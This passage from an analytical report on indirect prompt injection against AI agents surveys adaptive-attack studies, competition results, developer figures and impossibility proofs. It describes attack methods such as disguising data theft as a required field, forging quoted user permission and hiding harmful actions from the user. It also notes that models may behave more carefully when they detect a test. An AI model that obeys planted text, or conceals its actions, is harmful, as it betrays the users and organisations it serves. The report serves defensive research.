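### Whether the test was fair

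The attackers had advantages that most criminals would lack. The reinforcement-learning attacker received the methods section of each defence's paper and could use the probabilities the target model assigned to particular words. The search attacker received the detectors' confidence scores. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, though nobody told them which defence, if any, was running. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take.

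A supplier attacking the example company could not watch the company's assistant work, and sending 800 strange emails might attract attention. But the supplier could rent the same model, build a similar assistant and practise on it privately before sending one email. Security researchers normally assume that an attacker knows how a defence works, since a defence that depends on secrecy fails once its design leaks. The test is therefore a fair check on any claim that a defence stops prompt injection.

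A rate of 99% means that the search eventually found a working text for 99% of scenarios, not that a typical planted text would work 99% of the time. In the contest, fewer than 1% of individual submissions succeeded in the spotlighting challenge on GPT-5 Mini. Contestants together broke all 29 of the scenarios that both they and the search attacked, while the search broke 69% of them. This comparison favours the contestants, because many people attempted most of these scenarios and the search had only one run at each.

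Nasr and colleagues also warn against using their figures to rank the defences, because they tested the defences on different benchmarks. They left out systems that fix an agent's plan before it reads any outside text, because most of the attack scenarios they chose could not have succeeded against such a design.

More than one study supports the basic finding. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites an earlier paper by Zhan and colleagues in which adaptive attacks bypassed each of eight defences against indirect injection more than half the time.

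### The Framing Gap

An attacker may not need an automated search. In *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026), an agent summarizes a web page while holding a made-up secret that it may send to only one trusted server. The researchers planted instructions in the page and recorded whether the agent tried to send the secret elsewhere or put it in its reply. Ten kinds of overt attack, tried 20 times each, never worked on GPT-4o. Instructions that presented the same leak as a routine part of the task, such as a required field, worked in 40% of trials overall and in every trial for two of the eight versions.

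Success depended heavily on the exact wording. Five paraphrases of one successful version had success rates ranging from 0 to 100%, and Rahman and Kim calculate that an attacker who tried three of them at random would have a 96% chance of finding one that worked. But thirteen pages they wrote from scratch around other pretexts failed in all 130 trials, so a working page is valuable to an attacker mainly because it can be adapted.

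Removing the prompt's secrecy rule raised the success rate of disguised requests only from 31.9% to 38.1%, and overt requests still failed. Rahman and Kim conclude that GPT-4o had treated the disguised requests as part of its task rather than overriding a refusal. A stricter rule against passing on the secret "in any form" stopped every disguised request, but the success rate rose to 48.8% when they removed that phrase and kept a list of forbidden methods.

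They also tested a SecAlign version of Llama 3.1 8B. It resisted a standard injection in all 20 trials, which confirms that they had set it up correctly, but it leaked the secret in 32.5% of trials with disguised requests. The same model without any separation leaked it in 21.2%. The difference could be due to chance, since repeated runs of one setup in the study differed by up to 13 points. SecAlign was also trained on text tasks, not tool use.

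The six models in the study all date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. Even at the time of the test, the ChatGPT product resisted all 48 valid attempts with similar pages. Rahman and Kim could not tell whether a newer model, a filter or something else was responsible. The study's least dated finding is that a model can get a perfect score on a benchmark of overt requests and still fail against a politer attempt at the same theft.

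### Defences that adaptive attacks have tested since

Researchers now test some new defences against adaptive attacks before publishing them, though the attacks vary greatly in strength. *MINE* (2026) presents a filter that removes suspicious passages and keeps the rest of the document. Its designers used full knowledge of the method and its settings to write an attack that placed on-topic text at both ends of a document. With Llama 3.1 70B, the attack succeeded 4.8% of the time on short documents and 23.2% on long ones. A search that learned from each failure might do better than this single planned attack.

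*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang et al., 2026) introduces RETA, which trains a model to check before each tool call whether the call follows from the user's request. An attacker cannot change that request, however often they reword the planted text. A second model generates the training attacks and is rewarded for their variety as well as their success. When it was rewarded for success alone, it kept repeating two templates, and the defence trained on its attacks did not generalize.

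On 40 AgentDojo cases, six kinds of adaptive attack against RETA succeeded on average 2.9% of the time on Qwen3-4B and 3.8% on Llama 3.1 8B. None succeeded more than 10% of the time. But the attacks were fairly weak. Their average success rate was only 32.1% against Qwen3-4B with no defence, even though He and colleagues had chosen cases in which that model was vulnerable. It was 12.5% against Meta-SecAlign, while the search used by Nasr and colleagues had beaten a larger Meta-SecAlign model 96% of the time. The best evidence for RETA is that it reduced the success rate of the strongest of the six attacks from 57.5% to 7.5%.

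An attack that fails completely can also make a defence look stronger than it is. *RAISED* (2026) reports that in tests of another trained defence, the attacking program mostly never achieved a first success, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper sensibly does not count this as robustness.

OpenAI has gone furthest with training against an attacker that keeps learning. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained an attacking model and several defending models together. The attacker earned a reward for each valid attack that succeeded, and the defenders earned rewards for resisting attacks while still finishing the user's task. Nasr and colleagues had noted that in image recognition, only training against attacks optimized during the training itself had produced meaningful robustness. GPT-Red also found more working attacks than human contestants had on a set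 of 2025 scenarios, so the human advantage that Nasr and colleagues observed may not have lasted.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red then attacked GPT-5.6 in those 2025 scenarios, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded. On harder attacks and kinds of task that OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the time. This is progress, since the attacker was strong and could query the model repeatedly. But the 4% is an average over attempts, so a persistent attacker could eventually break a higher share of scenarios. GPT-5.6 had also been trained against this attacker's methods.

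Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a different attacker in November 2026. Sixteen AI agents worked in teams on each of 100 scenarios, shared notes, and made as many as 320 attempts between them. They tried to trigger harmless tool calls unrelated to the user's task, such as logging a blood pressure reading while the user booked a tutor, so a model could not pass by recognizing a familiar kind of harmful request. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the agents succeeded, with Google's additional defences outside the model switched off.

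| Model attacked | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 66% | 90% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 92% | 99% | 99% |

Gemini 4 Argon looked invulnerable until an equally capable model attacked it. A robustness score can therefore become outdated as attackers gain access to better models, even if the defence stays the same. These attack success rates may be higher than they would be for theft because the attacks had harmless goals. A model that logs an unwanted reading might still refuse to send out a salary list.

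Attacks succeeded much less often in a smaller test on AgentDojo with Google's external defences switched on. The attack directed by GLM-5.3 succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts, while an older public attack succeeded in 2.

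## How often attacks succeed against current models

A model's attack success rate depends on the attacks and tasks used to test it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that contestants in a public competition succeeded in 0.5% of their attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model. When the researchers reran a sample of the attacks that had worked on any of 13 models, 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5. On a benchmark of very strong attacks from the security company Gray Swan, a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. In a web browser, Anthropic's automated attacker succeeded 8.0% of the time when the model had no additional safeguards.

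### What the rate counts

Suppose a tester prepares ten scenarios and tries 100 planted texts in each. If 50 attempts succeed, all in the same scenario, the attack success rate is 5% per attempt and 10% per scenario. If the 50 successes are spread over all ten scenarios, the rate is still 5% per attempt but 100% per scenario.

Testers can also measure the share of attackers who succeed. If ten people make 100 attempts each, and one of them succeeds 50 times while the others always fail, then 10% of the attackers succeeded. The average success rate across all attempts is only 5%, which doesn't show that one attacker succeeded half the time.

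The success rate per attempt is the better guide to how likely one email from an ordinary attacker is to work. The rate per scenario shows how often an attacker who keeps trying eventually succeeds. It is meaningless without the number of attempts, because it can only rise as that number grows.

### Repeated attempts

Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − p. If attempts are independent, the chance that k of them all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

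1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. The attacker reaches an even chance after 69 attempts, or after about 690 if better training cuts the rate to 0.1%. When success rates are this small, cutting the rate tenfold means an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success.

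Real attempts are not independent, so repeated attempts can succeed less often than the formula for independent attempts predicts. For Opus 4.5, where one attempt succeeds 4.7% of the time, the formula predicts a success rate of 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The Decoder reports measured rates of 33.6% and 63%.

One reason for the gap is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success in half of the scenarios and no chance in the other half, the average success rate is 1%. After 100 attempts per scenario, the attacker has broken only about 43% of scenarios, compared with 63% if every scenario had a 1% chance per attempt. The similarity between one person's attempts also widens the gap.

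Attackers succeed more often as they learn from failures. In the competition, successes against each model rose roughly in line with attempts, but for several models they rose faster when contestants apparently found texts they could reuse.

### A competition with 272,000 attempts

Gray Swan ran the competition over three weeks, with a prize pool of $40,000 and support from AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of them succeeded, which is 3.2%. (The contest that Nasr and colleagues used to test published defences drew slightly more people.)

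In most scenarios, the planted text had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the reply. In one, the user asks an agent to check for urgent email, and the attack must make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from its summary. Requiring concealment lowers the reported rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts but concealed it in only about half of those, so its overall rate was 8.5%. For a company worried about stolen files, 16% may be the more relevant figure, since the damage is done even if the user notices the attack afterwards.

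Attacks succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which contestants broke in every scenario. They succeeded least often against Opus 4.5, at 0.5% of attempts, but contestants still broke it at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. Resistance had little to do with general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a difficult science test, but attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded less often, at 4.8% of attempts. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a developer's training methods affect resistance more than a model's capability does.

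Attacks transferred more readily from resistant models to weak ones than the other way round. The researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker can therefore gain more by developing attacks on a resistant model than on a weak one. One participant wrote all 63 versions of a template that presented the conversation as a simulation, and with small changes it worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

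Many attacks that had succeeded against a model failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model. Against the Claude and GPT models, repeated attacks succeeded at least half the time. A text that has worked once is therefore far more likely to succeed than the average attempt, though it won't work every time.

Dziemian and colleagues go too far in calling their rates an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks. Contestants did have unusual advantages, since they could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. But the rates average over contestants of very different skill, and any success a contestant chose not to submit for judging counted as a failure. A skilled attacker with the same information could do much better than 0.5% or 8.5%.

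### Figures from the developers

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, reports results separately by setting and by safeguard. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the figures below describe the previous version.

Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with and without added safeguards against prompt injection. Prompt injection probes inspect each tool result before the model acts on it. Auto mode combines these probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. In the table, the added safeguard is auto mode for browsing and the probes alone for the other settings. "Computer use" means operating a screen with a mouse and keyboard.

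| Setting | Tries per scenario | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken | Attempts, with safeguard | Scenarios, with safeguard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Coding, older attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browsing | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

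Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, generated the attacks in the coding and computer-use tests. Gray Swan had optimized Shade on the test scenarios, an advantage that a real attacker would usually lack.

The probes cut the stronger attacker's success rate per attempt in coding by more than three quarters, but the number of scenarios it broke fell only from 38 to 36, because even a much weaker attack usually succeeds at least once in 200 attempts. The older attacker's results also show that attempts are not independent. If they were, a 2.05% success rate per attempt would break about 39 of the 40 scenarios in 200 attempts, but the attacker broke 18.

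Auto mode had no failures in the 110 browsing scenarios, which is encouraging, but a system that failed in 2.7% of such scenarios would still get this result about 5% of the time. Anthropic also reused attacks it had generated by testing them on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody had adapted them to Fable 5.1 or to auto mode.

Much of the coding result reflects the older Claude Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5.1, because Anthropic's software passes requests that look like possible misuse for hacking to the older model. Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests in the stronger attacker's test, and every successful attack came from its replies. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a success. This is good evidence that Fable 5.1 resists these attacks, but not proof that it is immune, because the software may have passed on the requests most likely to succeed. The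 combined result still matters to customers, since a successful attack through either model can alter their code.

Tests disagree about which setting is weakest, though coding looks weakest in the table. Gray Swan also keeps a benchmark of attacks from its public competitions, and Anthropic used 1,804 of them. Without protections specific to injection, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded within 15 attempts 4.1% of the time in computer use, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% with other tools. Contestants in the public competition had most success with tool use, at 4.82% of attempts. VentureBeat reports that for the older Claude Opus 4.6, no attacks succeeded in 200 attempts in coding, while 78.6% had succeeded by the 200th attempt in computer use. The order probably depends on where attackers have recently improved, so a good result in last year's test does not show that the same kind of agent is safe now.

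Across all settings of the benchmark, the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.1% with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. Among other developers' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate with 15 attempts, at 9.2%. Gray Swan ran the benchmark, which makes the comparison more credible than a test by Anthropic alone. However, the conditions were not identical, because Gray Swan accessed the other models through their public services, which may have added protections.

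For Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test. It also reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions, so better injection scores do not mean a model is safer in every respect.

OpenAI reports a robustness score, the share of attacks that fail. In results it published on 7 October, GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection, so 2.87% of the indirect attacks succeeded (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). Fable 5.1's attack success rate in browsing was similar, at 2.64%, but the companies ran different tests, so the two figures can't be used to compare the models' safety. VentureBeat pointed out that for the earlier GPT-5.5, OpenAI had tested only attacks it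 already knew, against the model's connections to other services.

Google DeepMind's agents broke 34% of scenarios for Gemini 4 Argon within 320 attempts. Because the agents adapted their attacks to the target, this result is more like the Shade results without probes than a score on known attacks.

Newer models are not always more resistant. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, analyzed the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injection. The analysts objected that Anthropic had disclosed this beneath a reassuring headline. According to Fable 5.1's card, the stronger coding attacker succeeded less often against Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, than against Fable 5.1 when neither had probes. Its success rate against Sonnet 5 was 19.47% per attempt.

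### Changing one variable at a time

If two tests use different models, attacks and safeguards, nobody can tell which of these caused the difference in their results. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) draws on a study of 14 models to present a method that uses adaptive attacks and changes one variable at a time. To learn whether a warning in the system prompt helps, for example, a tester would change only the warning and keep the model, the tools, the user's task and the number of tries the attacker gets the same.

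In July, the attack success rate against Claude Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark was 2.0% after 15 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In September Anthropic reported a rate of 4.8%, but it had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results, and the new figure included replies from fallback models. The rise is therefore no evidence that Opus 5 got worse.

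The effect of reasoning before a reply is easier to isolate because testers can switch reasoning off in some models. Against Shade in computer use, reasoning cut the attack success rate per attempt from 3.57% to 0.18% for Opus 5 and from 4.86% to 2.25% for Sonnet 5. Against the stronger coding attacker, it cut Sonnet 5's rate from 40.30% to 19.47%, but Opus 5's rate was higher with reasoning (90.93%) than without it (84.94%). Reasoning seems to help in most cases, but testing only one model in one setting could have missed the exception.

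This comparison was initially wrong because Gray Swan's earlier runs "without thinking" on Claude 5 models had used reasoning, after a default setting in Anthropic's API changed. Gray Swan discovered the error, and Anthropic corrected the figures in the September card.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

People have used direct injection on real products since 2022, when users took over a recruitment company's Twitter bot, and many people have extracted system prompts. There is much less evidence that criminals have stolen data through indirect injection.

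Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools to attack AI agents through indirect prompt injection. This is evidence of intent, but the tools may not have stolen anything. Similarly, surveys that count public web pages with planted text measure how often people try, and some of those people may be researchers or pranksters. To show harm, investigators would also need records of an assistant that read the page, obeyed it and sent information out.

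Cross cites an IBM estimate that a breach caused by prompt injection costs $5.89 million on average. Taken at face value, the estimate suggests that some companies have suffered such breaches, but it does not show how many there were or separate those caused by planted text from those caused by messages users typed.

The Copilot flaws described earlier have no known victims. In its headline about OWASP's new list in August 2026, Infosecurity Magazine called prompt injection the biggest risk "despite limited incidents".

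### Why tests can succeed often while known thefts stay rare

The number of thefts that become known depends on much more than the model. As a rough calculation,

known thefts = N × a × p × d

where N is the number of outside documents that assistants read, a is the share containing planted text meant to steal data, p is the chance that such a text succeeds, and d is the share of thefts that somebody detects. Laboratory tests measure part of p.

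Suppose, as an invented example, that assistants read 10 million outside documents a day and one in a million contains such a text. If 1% of those ten daily texts succeed, there are about 37 thefts a year, and if victims detect one in ten, about four become known. If criminals instead planted such a text in one document in 10,000, there would be ten thefts a day with the same models.

The value of p is also usually lower outside the laboratory. Anthropic selected its browsing scenarios so that the model always encountered the attack, whereas an attack in a supplier's email can work only if the system retrieves that email. A test may also count any unwanted action as a success, but stealing data requires access to something valuable and a way to send it out. Criminals can also use ordinary phishing or exploit a flaw in the software around the model. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes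 how a malicious browser extension could forge a user's click and make Claude for Chrome read that user's Gmail, without having to persuade the model.

Some differences make the laboratory figures too low. For example, models may behave more carefully when they recognize a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that in 43% of Mythos 5.2's behavioural audit transcripts, Anthropic's review of the model's internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a choice the model made. The audit covered general behaviour rather than injection, and cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Such awareness could make a model seem more resistant to injection than it is, but nobody has shown by how much.

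Detection is the least certain factor. An attack that meets the competition's standard leaves nothing suspicious in the reply, and the user may never read the long record of tool calls behind it.

Low success rates could also rise quickly. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If the recipients use the same assistant, their risks are not independent. An attacker who has privately found a text that works half the time could expect it to work on about 500 of the thousand assistants, even if the average success rate in published tests is below 1%. This assumes that each assistant reads the email and has a way to send data out.

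## Whether prompt injection can be ruled out in principle

Tests can show that attacks rarely succeed, but not that every possible attack will fail. The NCSC doubts that a complete fix will ever come, and OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", according to Fortune (2025). These are forecasts based on experience, whereas two papers from 2026 argue that complete prevention is impossible. One bases its argument on how current models process text, while the other's would apply even to a model that separated instructions from data perfectly.

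### The inseparability argument

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, reason from four premises:

1. Trusted instructions and untrusted text pass through the same layers of a model, which represents both with the same kind of hidden state.
2. Some hidden states could have come from either kind of text, so no classifier can always identify the source from the state.
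3. Untrusted text influences the hidden states from which the model chooses its actions.
4. An attacker can express the same message in a practically endless number of ways, and training covers only some of them.

They conclude that no mechanism inside such a model can guarantee "semantic-faithful control". A model has this property if its decisions to refuse a request, call a tool or write to memory depend on what an untrusted message means and not on how the sender worded or encoded it. From this they infer that prompt injection cannot be completely prevented in these models.

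The first premise holds for nearly all current models. Pant and colleagues exclude the exceptions from their theorem: models that process trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders, models whose attention cannot carry untrusted text into the trusted computation, and systems in which outside software controls which tool calls are allowed.

### Total variation distance

The second premise rests on a standard result from statistics. Let P(z) be the probability of hidden state z when the text is trusted, and Q(z) its probability when the text is untrusted. The total variation distance between the two distributions is

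TV = ½ Σ |P(z) − Q(z)|,

where the sum runs over all possible states. TV is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they are disjoint, meaning that no state can come from both kinds of text. If both kinds are equally common, the error rate of the best possible classifier is

½(1 − TV).

As an invented example, suppose hidden states fall into three groups:

| Group | Trusted text | Untrusted text |
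|---|---:|---:|
| A | 98% | 0% |
| B | 2% | 2% |
| C | 0% | 98% |

Here TV = ½(0.98 + 0 + 0.98) = 0.98. A classifier can label every state in groups A and C correctly, but in group B it can only guess. Since 2% of states are in group B and half the guesses are wrong, the error rate is 1%, which matches ½(1 − 0.98). The error is zero only if group B is empty.

### Whether the states overlap

Pant and colleagues prove that system prompts and user messages overlap at the model's input. A token has the same embedding whoever wrote it, and between 62% and 82% of the tokens in their collection of system prompts also appeared in ordinary users' messages. But the model's later layers combine each token with the text before it, including the role label, and Pant and colleagues only assume that the resulting states overlap. They write that their main result does not need this assumption, but their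 proof relies on it for the states that control the model's actions.

They support the assumption with measurements on Llama 3.1 8B, comparing the hidden states of 300 system prompts with those of 300 user messages. The maximum mean discrepancy between the two sets rose from 0.61 at the first layer to 0.91 at layer 8, then fell to 0.76 at the last. Maximum mean discrepancy measures how far apart two distributions lie, not how much they overlap. For example, the even and odd numbers up to a million have no number in common, so their total variation distance is 1, but their maximum mean discrepancy is close to zero because they are spread over the same range.

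*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) supports the opposite conclusion. It proves that in standard models, two different token sequences almost surely (with probability one, given random starting weights) produce different hidden states at the last token. The paper also reports billions of comparisons on six models, which found no two prompts with the same state. If attackers cannot forge role labels, text under a tool label always follows a different sequence from text in the system prompt. The states then never coincide exactly, so TV is 1 and the best possible error is zero.

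Pant and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that attackers can forge labels by typing them. Attackers can forge ordinary delimiters this way, but not properly handled reserved tokens. A better reply is that the best possible classifier may depend on differences too small for the model to use, and that quantization, which rounds a model's numbers to save memory, can erase those differences. Nikolaou and colleagues' proof therefore undermines the claim that the error must be above zero, but it does not show that models separate the two kinds of text well in practice.

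Experiments suggest that a model's hidden states often contain the information needed to detect an injection, but that the model fails to use it. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained simple classifiers to predict from these states whether the latest tool result contained an injection. On tasks and attacks left out of training, the AUC was between 0.934 and 0.979 for eight models. A program then rewrote injections until Qwen3-8B obeyed them, and the classifier still detected them with an AUC of 0.999. The rewriting targeted only the model, so an attacker who also targeted the classifier might do better.

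Gupta and Tembey caution that high scores of this kind can come from the length or position of a passage. Yu and colleagues controlled for such cues when they tested whether a classifier could use hidden states to tell a command meant to be carried out from the same command quoted as data. Their classifier had an AUC of 0.92, against 0.51 for one that used only features such as length and punctuation. The score of 0.92 does not prove that the two groups of states overlap, because a better classifier might separate them completely.

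### From a possible error to a successful attack

Even if the states do overlap, the size of the error matters, because a company could ignore an error of one in a trillion. The formula gives an error above zero whether TV is 0.98 or differs from 1 only in the twelfth decimal place, and Pant and colleagues don't calculate TV for any model.

The formula also averages over ordinary text, whereas an attacker chooses what to send. If group B in the example above contained only polite phrases such as "thank you for your message", the 1% error would be harmless. If it contained a command to forward files, an attacker would send only that command, and the classifier would do no better than chance. Pant and colleagues therefore add a version in which the attacker picks the text that makes TV as small as possible. They expect TV to fall as the attacker's computing budget grows, but say they have not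 proved it.

The third premise is correct, because an assistant can't summarize an email without being influenced by it. But an email can influence the wording of a summary without causing a tool call. Pant and colleagues tried five injection techniques on two small models, and both models refused every harmful request. The replies did change in length and tone. The researchers present this as evidence of influence but concede that it doesn't break their own rule.

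The fourth premise, that training cannot guarantee the right decision on an unseen wording, is also correct, but they wrongly conclude in their proof that the decision will be wrong. A teacher who has checked a pupil's answers to 100 additions cannot guarantee the next answer, but it doesn't follow that the pupil will eventually make a mistake.

Semantic-faithful control also does not guarantee resistance to prompt injection. A model that sent out the salary list whenever an email asked for it, in any wording or code, would have this property but be completely insecure. Enforced separation does not guarantee security either. Pant and colleagues cite ASIDE's rotated embeddings as an example of the separation their theorem requires, but some injections succeeded against ASIDE.

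The argument does establish that training on examples of attacks can't guarantee that a model of this kind will handle the next attack correctly, however many examples the developer includes and however well the model does on them. Finding out whether the failure rate can become low enough to ignore requires measurement.

### A similar proof about filters

*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) gives a different impossibility proof, checked by computer, for filters that rewrite prompts before the model reads them. It shows that no such filter can leave every safe prompt unchanged, treat similar prompts similarly, and make every output safe all at once.

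Suppose each prompt has a risk score and is safe only if that score is below 0.5. The filter must leave prompts that score 0.4, 0.49 and 0.499 unchanged. If it makes no sudden jumps, it must also leave a prompt at exactly 0.5 unchanged, which is not safe. When risk rises steeply enough near the threshold, some prompts above it also get through.

The proof is sound, but most real defences don't meet its conditions. It assumes that a defence makes no sudden jumps, whereas a detector that blocks everything above a threshold does. Bhatt and colleagues also exclude training, changes to the model's architecture, filters on its output and human review. They show separately, for finite sets of prompts and without the assumption about jumps, that a filter that makes everything safe must turn some different prompts into the same one. This loses information, but a company loses little if the filter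 replaces a malicious email with a harmless one.

### Contextual integrity

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that separating instructions from data would not be enough to rule out prompt injection. They start from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of privacy. Under this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the norms of its setting. For example, a doctor may send a patient's test results to a specialist but not to the patient's employer.

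Each norm has five parameters. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend them from sharing information to taking actions. In one of their examples, the sender of an email asks for a travel refund and says that the department head has approved it. The table shows the parameters for that email, assuming that the sender is an employee and the recipient is an assistant that can make payments.

| Parameter | What it specifies | In the refund email |
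|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who makes the request | The employee |
| Receiver | Who gets the result | The employee, who gets the money |
| Subject | Whose data or interests are at stake | The company |
| Information type | What data or action the sender requests | A payment for travel |
| Transmission principle | What authorizes it | The department head's approval |

If the approval is genuine, the assistant should pay. If the employee invented it, only the last entry is false, and the assistant cannot tell this from the email. The email does not need to contain a command to the assistant.

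Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument assumes that an agent must sometimes act on outsiders' claims, that an attacker can send the same message as an honest person, and that the agent has no other evidence to tell the two apart when it decides. Suppose an honest employee and a dishonest one send the same request for payment. The agent observes the same thing in both cases, so it pays with the same probability, p. It wrongly pays the dishonest employee with probability p and wrongly refuses the honest one with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is ½ or more.

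A rule that rejects all such claims therefore blocks the true ones too. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend the point to arguments about consequences. An email may urge the assistant to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday. Confirming helps the user if the client exists, but the same sentence is an attack if the client is made up.

Good evidence supports the premise that agents need outside text. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 tasks for *AgentDyn* that an agent can finish only by following a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a request to log in first. GPT-4o completed 53% of them with no defence, 10% with the detector PIGuard and none with Protect AI's detector. But the researchers had told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, so the results exaggerate how much these detectors would reduce task completion if a company's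 assistant could ask.

The proof is valid, but it does not determine the best policy, which depends on how common and how costly each error is. Suppose refusing an honest claim costs the company $10 in delay and paying a false one costs $500. Paying on the sender's word is then cheaper than refusing only if fewer than one claim in 51 is false. The share of false claims would probably rise once dishonest employees learned that the assistant paid without checking.

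### The email experiments

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested existing defences on 4,200 pairs of business emails they had generated. The emails in each pair differed in one clause. One version claimed that the assistant already had authority to reply, and the other said only that an automated reply would be fine. The detectors Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2 had AUCs of 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

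The detectors missed these emails because they were trained to find injections, and the emails contained none of the usual wording. A detector trained on claims of authority might recognize them, but it still could not determine from the email alone whether a claim was true.

The researchers also gave each email to an assistant whose user had asked only for a summary or another reading task, so any reply it sent was a mistake. Llama 3.3 70B replied in 49.8% of cases when the email was neutral and 54.0% when it included the false claim of authority. The SecAlign version, trained to resist injection, replied in 85.1% and 88.2% of cases, respectively. The training evidently made the model worse at staying within the user's request. But the false claim raised each model's rate by only three to four percentage points, so these figures are weak evidence that deception caused the mistakes.

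The SecAlign training also made the model worse at flagging injections. The researchers asked both models to summarize emails containing 4,300 human-written injections and to flag anything suspicious. Neither model sent an email, but the original flagged 89.8% of the injections and the SecAlign version flagged 54.6%.

An adaptive attack gives stronger evidence that false context can mislead a model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote emails meant to make another copy of itself send a reply the user had not requested, and revised them after each failure. It succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios within 45 attempts each, while the original unrevised emails succeeded in 0.67%. The attacker's first email worked in 61.4% of cases, so repeated attempts explain only part of the difference. The best emails, unchanged, worked on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases and on Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%. Newer versions of these models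 have since appeared.

The most common method was to quote a forged earlier message in which the user appeared to give permission. The model had correctly treated the same permission as an outsider's claim when the sender merely asserted it, but treated it as the user's own instruction when it appeared in a quoted message.

### Checking claims by a separate route

An assistant could check the claim by asking the user, or software could look for the quoted message in the sent folder. In the experiment, the assistant had instructions to send the email directly without asking. The 96.7% therefore applies only to an agent that has to judge an unverified claim alone.

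Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that verification can remove the ambiguity. If the department head records approvals in a system that employees can't edit, the assistant can tell the honest and dishonest refund requests apart, so the proof does not apply to them. They say they have not shown that every deployment has an indistinguishable pair, but they argue that attackers can invent endless contexts, while each verification method covers only some.

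The defender is in a better position than this suggests, because a company can attach the check to the action instead of verifying every story. If every refund needs a recorded approval, the rule applies whatever reason the assistant is given for paying one. However, somebody has to record the approvals, and an honest employee whose manager forgot to do so will have to wait. For actions that depend on facts nobody has recorded, such as whether a client is really upset, the assistant must still ask someone or act at some risk.

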